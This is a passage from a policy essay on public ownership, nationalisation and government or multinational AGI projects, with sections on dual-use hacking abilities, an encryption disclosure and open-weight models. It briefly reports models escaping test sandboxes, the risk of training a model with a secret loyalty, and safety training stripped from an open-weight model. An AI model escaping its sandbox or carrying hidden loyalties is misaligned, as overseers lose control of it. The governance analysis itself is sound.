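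The American Action Forum objects that one owner with directors on every company's board would weaken competition. Weaker competition would raise prices but might improve safety, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disasters are less likely when developers care less about beating each other. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but his bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. That might stop it from voting for all of them to slow down together, which would be the most useful vote it could cast.

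David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, is more worried about censorship and surveillance. He blamed AI companies' chief executives for frightening the public, and said he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on them. But he thought nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He predicted that officials would use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

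This is a serious objection to giving a public body half the votes, even though the bill has some protections, such as publishing how the commission votes. It is a much weaker objection to a claim on profit alone, which gives officials no right to change a model's outputs. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues, however, that even a minority stake becomes a means of control when politicians also have influence over the business.

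A government's influence over a company may matter more than its stake. In August 2025, Nvidia reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China in exchange for export licences, although the government had not taken a stake in the company.

### Giving up the votes

Kalash would let the state share in the profits but keep it out of the companies' decisions. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI would hold the shares. The shares would carry few or no votes, and any directors the fund appointed would have a narrow financial duty. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no promise of a bailout.

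Sanders wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions, and these safeguards would remove most of that control. Todd Tucker, a supporter quoted in *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), considers democratic control a bigger reason for public shares than money. Kalash would leave safety to general laws, enforced by independent regulators and courts. That division is sensible, but Congress has not yet passed such a law for frontier models, so for now the public would receive money from its shares but no protection from harmful decisions.

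Some of the conflict would remain even with the safeguards. A firewall can keep the officials who test a model from considering its developer's share price, but it can't do this for the president and Congress, who are in charge of both the regulator and the fund and would like to take credit for the fund's cheques.

If the shares don't carry votes, an ordinary tax could serve much the same purpose. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM.", according to Axios. One advantage of shares is that they capture value before there are profits to tax. A tax on OpenAI's profits would have raised nothing in 2025, whereas 5% of its shares would now be worth $62.5 billion, though the government would have to sell them to spend that money.

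The public could also have a say without owning anything. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to have a federal charter and to include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on their boards. Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Avi-Yonah would give the government a golden share in each leading developer. Neither plan would give the government a new financial reason to approve a dangerous model, though a president could still use a golden share to punish a company he disliked.

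## Projects run by one government or by several

Even a government that owned half of an AI company would have to work through the company's board. In a government project, officials would directly decide when training starts and stops, and the state would acquire the finished model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have such a project by 2027 or 2028. According to the summary in *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, he expected Washington to bring the leading laboratories and cloud companies into a consortium as AI approached or passed human intelligence. He expected the companies to join voluntarily, for national security.

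His main reason was military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his view that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give its owner "complete dominance" over states without it. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Some of the people who would lose their companies to a government project are sympathetic to the idea. Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if a government project built AGI, though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier interview in which he said that OpenAI had asked for public money before it turned to investors, but nobody in government was interested.

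### How an American project would work

The president would probably command the project, since its purpose would be national defence, and a department or intelligence agency would run it from day to day. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes adding a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give this board the legal power to block important steps, such as training a new model.

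Companies could supply staff and computing under contract, so the project could pay company salaries rather than government ones. Officials could also pressure companies that refused. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of supplies and services needed for defence. If he sent nearly all advanced chips to the project, nobody else could train a frontier model, although every company would still belong to its shareholders. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without help from Congress or the courts, and it wouldn't stop engineers from resigning.

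The government would hold the weights, ideally in data centres with no connection to the internet, so that a thief could not copy them from abroad. Without a connection, customers could not use the model either, so the project would need a separate, less secure copy to sell or enough public money to operate without sales.

Someone would also have to decide whether to use the model for weapons, medicine or building the next model. One way to limit this power is to give the project fewer tasks. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that the project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them.

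### Theft, racing and democratic authority

Protecting model weights from theft is the most practical argument for a single project. The RAND Corporation has defined five levels of security for weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a capable state. Companies may have improved their security since, but a government can vet staff and warn of foreign plots in ways companies cannot.

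Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have more money and fewer systems to defend. But it would attract more serious attacks, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies do. The government could also provide or require strong security at each company. It already protects secrets at competing weapons makers, so security alone seems a weak reason to merge AI developers.

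A single project would also end racing between American companies. It could apply one set of rules for pausing, without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because of that risk. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it appears, because teams inside the project might still compete, regulation could also slow down separate companies, and rivals have some reason to check each other's systems and publish safety research.

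Pooling American chips could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooling brings its next model forward by three months. Its lead grows to nine months, some or all of which it could spend on a pause for safety work. But if China responds by pooling its own chips and gains four months, the American lead falls to five. It would also be hard to pause a project that politicians had founded to beat China, however long its lead.

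The democratic argument for a government project is that a few executives should not make decisions that could affect everybody, and that voters can dismiss a government. This is a good argument in principle, but voters need to know what the government is doing, and the Manhattan Project is a bad precedent for that. Belfield recounts that its money went into a secret account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Elections are also slow compared with AI development, since a developer may replace its best model several times in one presidential term.

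### One chain of command

Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies work at the frontier, each has experts who could recognise and expose another's misconduct. In a single project, the only people able to do this would work for the organisation they were accusing, which would make it easier, for example, to train a model with a secret loyalty to one person. Without competitors, the project would also have little reason to sell its best model, so insiders could keep its abilities to themselves.

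Katzke and Futerman make the same point about the military advantage that is supposed to justify the project. An AI that could defeat foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it an advantage over everyone else in their own country and make a coup more likely to succeed. If progress were fast enough, the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*.

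The government can already pressure private developers, as it did Anthropic in June 2026, but they have some power to resist. The government then had to negotiate with Anthropic, which also challenged its blacklisting by the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. The head of a government laboratory could object, resign or talk to Congress, but would have little chance of getting a judge to overrule the president.

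A good design could reduce the danger, for instance by letting many companies sell the project's models. Forethought worries that these checks would depend on policy, so a government that no longer liked them could remove them. By contrast, a company that faces competition has to sell good products whether or not officials want it to.

Forethought's writers are very unsure of their conclusion. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, at under 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a slower race, if having a single project would slow it.

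### How rivals would respond

Katzke and Futerman start from an assumption made by people who want to race to superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

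An American project could avoid this danger in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might hide its progress, but energy use, chip purchases and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win, perhaps by stealing the model's weights. In that case the United States would not have a large enough lead to spend extra time on safety.

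Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a similar view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI, and call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, but think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman are more worried that an attack would start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

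Supporters of a project often answer that racing is unavoidable, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
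| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. So the state should hold back if q is more than 1/9.

That is a low threshold, but it depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, the state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would cooperate, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would always race. The dispute is therefore mostly about how good it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman think winning would be bad even for the winner, which might lose control of the AI or lose its own democracy. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about both risks.

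They also show how a sensible government could end up racing to build superintelligence. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if America builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will choose to build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would change their minds, but only if they could verify that China was keeping to it.

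Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Such a difference seems doubtful now that the most capable models are commercial products. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

The argument works best against a project whose purpose is military dominance. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually and spread between countries, governments have less reason to race or to bomb each other's data centres. A government project devoted to safety might alarm rivals less, but only if they believed safety was its real purpose.

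### Replacing the customers

A secret project would also lose the income that now pays for frontier models. At recent rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in roughly $118 billion a year, and investors supply even more. The five biggest technology companies plan capital spending of over 2% of American GDP in 2026, a far larger share than the Manhattan Project took. A government project would not need all of this, since many of those data centres serve customers. But Congress would have to keep paying for new chips every few years, even when voters were more worried about other issues.

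The project could sell access to its models. Sales would bring in money and help it find faults, since millions of users would notice problems that a few thousand officials would miss. But selling access would reduce the secrecy that was one of the reasons for creating the project, and foreign companies might hesitate to send confidential documents to a laboratory run by the American military.

### Seven safeguards

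Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a government project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

| Feature | What it involves | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, emergency messages and protection for staff who object | Leaders hearing of a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Limits at which work must stop, and ways for both staff and leaders to stop it | Haste carrying a training run past a known danger |
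| Board oversight | Technical experts with binding powers from Congress | Managers approving their own plans |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A team that estimates the chance of catastrophe but does not manage the risks | The people responsible for a risk playing it down |
| Geopolitics division | Plans for theft, military threats, a rival's success or an internal power grab | Leaders improvising in a crisis |
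| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with a treaty, perhaps built into chips | A race that continues because neither side can check the other |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI may do in the project's own research | AI speeding up research until people can't supervise it |

Staff would report every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and whenever computing grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two and Google DeepMind's a factor of six, so a thousandfold increase in computing would produce about ten reports under OpenAI's rule and four under Google DeepMind's. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than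 one.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. This would limit the damage a saboteur could do by raising false alarms. The president could also order a halt, but only through a designated person at the site, because a data centre cut off from the internet can't have a remote switch.

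Before a model moved to its next stage, its developers would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Nuclear regulators similarly expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for an AI much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project would probably have to pause.

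These are sensible protections against accidents and wishful thinking. They would do less to stop a president who wanted to misuse the project, because most of them pass information up to the president and the board. The board's legal powers would help if its members were willing to defy the president and the courts moved quickly. The design is weakest here, and a law giving Congress its own on-site inspectors, with the right to report what they saw to members of both parties, would strengthen it.

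### Calls for nationalisation in 2026

In June 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said that people who wanted to nationalise the AI laboratories had the momentum. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been telling other executives this for six months. Karp was warning against nationalisation, and he blamed this momentum on companies that attributed layoffs to AI. Others would welcome nationalisation.

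In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the companies may never make lasting profits, because models go out of date within months and free ones are close behind. Under their plan, research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres.

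Investors have since rushed to buy Anthropic's shares, so the condition is nowhere near being met. If it were, the government could buy the companies cheaply, and a bankruptcy court could release them from many of their huge computing contracts. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil service scales and let those who objected leave. That would empty the laboratories today, but it would do less damage after a crash had reduced pay everywhere. Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, might well survive such a crash and keep the lead, which would leave the public laboratories as another example of public AI, though with better staff than most.

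The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalise AI companies while they are still powerful. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. He cites the researcher Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, partly because France paid owners heavily when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He regards nationalisation as a matter of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

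His legal argument is weak. Directing a company's orders and supplies is very different from taking the company without payment, which the Constitution forbids. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. At November's prices, buying Anthropic and OpenAI would have cost roughly $3 trillion, about three years of American defence spending. Belfield adds that technology companies make up around a third of the value of the main American share index, so seizing them would also hurt ordinary savers, and few presidents would want to be responsible for that.

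Some on the left have doubts about nationalization even if it could be done. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that bosses use AI to cheapen labour and would continue to do so under a new owner. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) accepts public ownership but warns that elites could remain in control, and suggests that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest stake in the technology. Ackerman's plan is particularly open to the objection about elite control. He fears AI's growing role in the security services, but seizing the companies under a defence law would give control of them to the president, who commands those services.

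### Projects shared between governments

If several governments ran a project together, it would be harder for any one of them to misuse the resulting AI. The main proposals differ on whether the United States would be a member and, if so, how much power it would keep.

| Design | Members | Votes | Money | Hardest step to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Mainly European states | One per state, if it copied CERN | Contributions based on national income | Keeping results secret |
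| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | By shares; 52% for the United States | Members invest and share profits | American acceptance of foreign shutdown switches |
| US-led allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Probably none; Washington decides after consulting | Governments, companies and investors | Allies paying without a vote |
| Airbus for AI | Middle powers such as Canada, France and Japan | No fixed rule | Public computing, state investment and sales | Which country does which work |

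CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that governments can share an expensive project for decades. But its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Publishing helps physics, but a laboratory that published the weights of frontier models would make them available to any army or criminal gang. Money would also be a problem. Belfield mentions a reported European plan, inspired by CERN, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is at most €20 billion a year, under a fifth of what Meta alone may spend in 2026. Tan and colleagues think research consortia like this serve the public well but have the wrong incentives for making a product people want to use.

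Intelsat was a more commercial venture. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite system. Members invested money, paid for what they used and received a return. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired others to build the satellites, which covered the world by 1969.

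The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite communications network alone. It shared the project because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed ground stations abroad. It got a quick deal by promising to renegotiate later, and in 1973 the new terms capped its votes at 40%. The founders avoided the hardest question, military use, because armed forces built their own satellites. But the same AGI model could serve both a telephone company and an air force, so governments sharing an AGI project would have to settle military use from the start.

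MacAskill bases a plan on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, so that China might be willing to join later. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI.

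The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that stopped training frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Members would pay in proportion to their shares, so the United States would pay $520 billion for a training run that cost $1 trillion, as MacAskill expects one to by the end of the decade. The United States could win ordinary votes alone. The most serious decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

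The founders' agreement matters because companies could buy shares but not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but not the founders' agreement, so under that text the United States could make every decision by itself.

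MacAskill's other protections are technical. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking the model would take six of them. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. An American government would find this very hard to accept, for the same reason it would dislike Bostrom's plan for foreign keys. MacAskill argues that allies could offer money, talent and first claim on new chips, or threaten to withhold the machines that make them. He admits that such threats seem unrealistic now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

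Belfield's proposed partnership would require less from the US government. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers, and companies would take part for profit. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies who paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries. That programme is also known for its delays and cost overruns. The partnership would start with a pilot project, and investment would grow if the pilot went well.

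Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. Private and national projects tie if their ranks are simply added up. The rankings are his own judgements, and the allied project's high ranks depend on allies having real influence, yet he expects the United States to consult them and then make the final decisions. The allies' main protection would be the threat to leave, which is weak for countries such as Japan and South Korea that rely on American troops.

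Tan and colleagues propose a joint project without the superpowers, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Airbus began when European governments combined national industries that were each too small to compete with Boeing. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Britain would each nominate a company or public laboratory. These organisations would train models together and sell them under one brand, while each country would adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres.

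The plan can start small. By its estimate, ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about $150,000 worth of computing. That would test whether the laboratories can work together, but with only about 1/800 of the computing used for the frontier training run in the earlier example. Customers may be harder to find than chips. In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while the French company Mistral had less than 4% even in France.

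Governments would also want jobs and contracts for their own companies. Airbus dealt with this by having wings built in Britain and tails in Spain, but Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas, to reduce the chance that politicians capture the company. They also want agreed milestones and a plan for closing the company if it misses them. Ministers who had spent billions on a national champion would find it difficult to carry out such a plan.

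## Whether the work can be divided by sector

Companies, governments and nonprofits each do part of this work badly, so one option is to give each only the part it does well. Under a strict division by sector, companies would build AI for civilian customers. Governments would build and hold anything military or dangerous, and nonprofits would study safety and serve people companies neglect, such as speakers of small languages.

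There are reasonable arguments for dividing the work by sector. Customers can tell whether a coding tool works, so competition gives its maker good incentives. Hart and colleagues' argument for public armies applies well to a model that can break into power stations. Safety research is hard to sell, so Arrow would have expected companies to do too little of it. A strict division would also make it clear whom to blame. If an AI system picked the wrong bombing target, voters could hold the government responsible, and no commercial engineers would find out from the news that their product was involved.

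Governments maintained a division of this sort for nuclear material but failed to maintain one for encryption. A similar division for AI would require separating civil models from dangerous ones, but developers don't build the two separately.

### One model with both uses

A model that understands code well enough to repair it can also see how to break it. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 as "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model as for the previous version, and all the gains came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The hacking ability may not have been entirely emergent, because Axios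 also reported that Chinese laboratories were deliberately tuning their models for such tasks. But a developer that wanted only the coding ability would probably still get much of the hacking ability.

Mathematical ability has the same problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Still, a model that is good at proving theorems will sometimes be able to prove that a cipher is weak, and its developer may not know this until somebody asks the model to try.

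Companies have responded by giving customers different levels of access instead of separating the models. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, even though the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic introduced several tiers of access for security teams in October, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This approach works only while the developer keeps the weights to itself, and it depends on safeguards that people sometimes get around.

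Under a strict division, the state would have to take over any model that crossed such a threshold. Each new general model is likely to be better at hacking than the last, so the state would soon hold all the frontier models and companies would sell older ones. This would amount to nationalising the frontier while losing the commercial customers who pay for it, and the Pentagon is a small customer compared with them.

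The rule would also punish honest testing, because a developer that looked hard for dangerous abilities and found one would lose its product, while a developer that didn't look could go on selling.

### Copies and staff

A state that took custody of a dangerous model would still have to deal with copies of similar models. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer watch for misuse or ban users, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

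Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less often but could still do most of its normal work. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, even without being altered, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

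Copying a large model is easier than running it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more chips for serving it. At $2 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour, which a criminal gang could afford but most hobbyists could not. Buying answers from a hosting company is cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

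The state would also need people who could run and study these models, and most such people work for companies. Politics can make the shortage worse. In August 2025 the US government revoked the security clearance of Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief data scientist and a leading expert on AI and cryptology. The agency's acting director had asked to keep him, according to The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From NSA Official to Not Fire Top Mind*. There was no evidence that his performance was the reason. A government laboratory could probably persuade many experts to join, but fewer will come if they can lose their careers over a past investigation.

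### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes much of their joint statement. Their researchers found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

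OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the encryption weaknesses first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics, don't have the same weaknesses. Both will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping anyone develop attacks on encryption.

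Before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly asked both companies to suspend their research on cryptography. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a narrower request to limit the work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The companies appear to have continued. In their statement, they argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

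A strict division would have given codebreaking to the NSA, so the companies would not have run these tests. Their models could still have found the weaknesses, and the companies might have sold those models without knowing this. The NSA might have made the same discovery, or known already, but it has a reason to keep quiet because it also spies on foreign networks. GCHQ, for example, kept its public-key method secret for 24 years. An agency will find it much harder to do nothing about a weakness that two companies also know about.

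However, the arrangement worked with little legal backing. The agency reportedly asked for cooperation, and the companies decided how much to give. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knew enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid. Any government without a briefing learned of the danger from a statement with no guidance on which encryption to replace first.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

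In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. According to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

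The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that by June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic profits from the fear of such models. It already sold a service that scans code for flaws, which The Decoder pointed out amounts to selling protection against the threat Glasswing publicises. Hindustan Times recalled that in 2019, when Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it in full later that year. But the danger this time was more than marketing. AISI, which has nothing to sell, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023.

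A company had quickly done a job that the strict division gives to the state, and in doing so it made decisions that affected everyone else's security. Its early confidentiality terms seemed to stop partners from publishing what they found. Anthropic said partners had asked for these protections, and it loosened them in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Power, water and health care were poorly represented until the June expansion, reported in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating its terms of access at that point.

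Anthropic had a security lapse too. In late March, researchers found nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files open to anyone on the web, including a draft announcement of Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Exposing a draft announcement is much less dangerous than exposing weights, but a state that relied on a company to guard a model would want to know how the mistake happened.

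Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, that according to Anthropic, the latest version of the model finds more flaws and is less likely to break out of its test environment.

### Claude and the Maven system

The American military already uses commercial AI in war. During the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

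Little is publicly known about what Claude did there. One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The episode therefore can't show whether a commercial model caused those deaths.

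A supplier may know little about how the military uses its model. Anthropic had spent months negotiating over how the military could use Claude, yet its chief executive could not say whether the military had used it in the war's most notorious strike.

The strict division works better here than it does for cryptography. The military could take an open-weight model, run it on its own secure computers and accept full responsibility for the results. It would not need a training programme or a company's permission, though its model would be some months out of date.

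### How many months a restriction buys

If a government or company withholds a dangerous model, other developers eventually match it, and some of them publish their weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability.

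| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 6 months |

The three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was its 93-day lag on 3 December. When its weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model, so the lag at release is a better guide to how soon a new ability will be available to everyone. For general ability, the lag at release can be as little as two months.

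Open-weight models seem to take longer to catch up at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for models released through most of 2025, and its later range of four to seven suggested that the gap had narrowed. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both AISI and CAISI were testing a model from June. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and on a test of attacks against Google's Chrome browser it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. By this one measure, Anthropic's restriction had gained about four months, although Anthropic had warned in June that rivals might need another six to twelve.

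Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. He is right if the goal is to withhold them permanently, but a lag of four to seven months is long enough to repair a great deal of software. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of these companies sell security products and may benefit from the warning, but AISI also describes the lag as preparation time.

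The real period is uncertain. Companies may have had the ability privately for months before the public models that Raschka counts came out, which would give defenders more time if they got access early. But a theft of the weights could end the period in a day.

### Six months with a dangerous model

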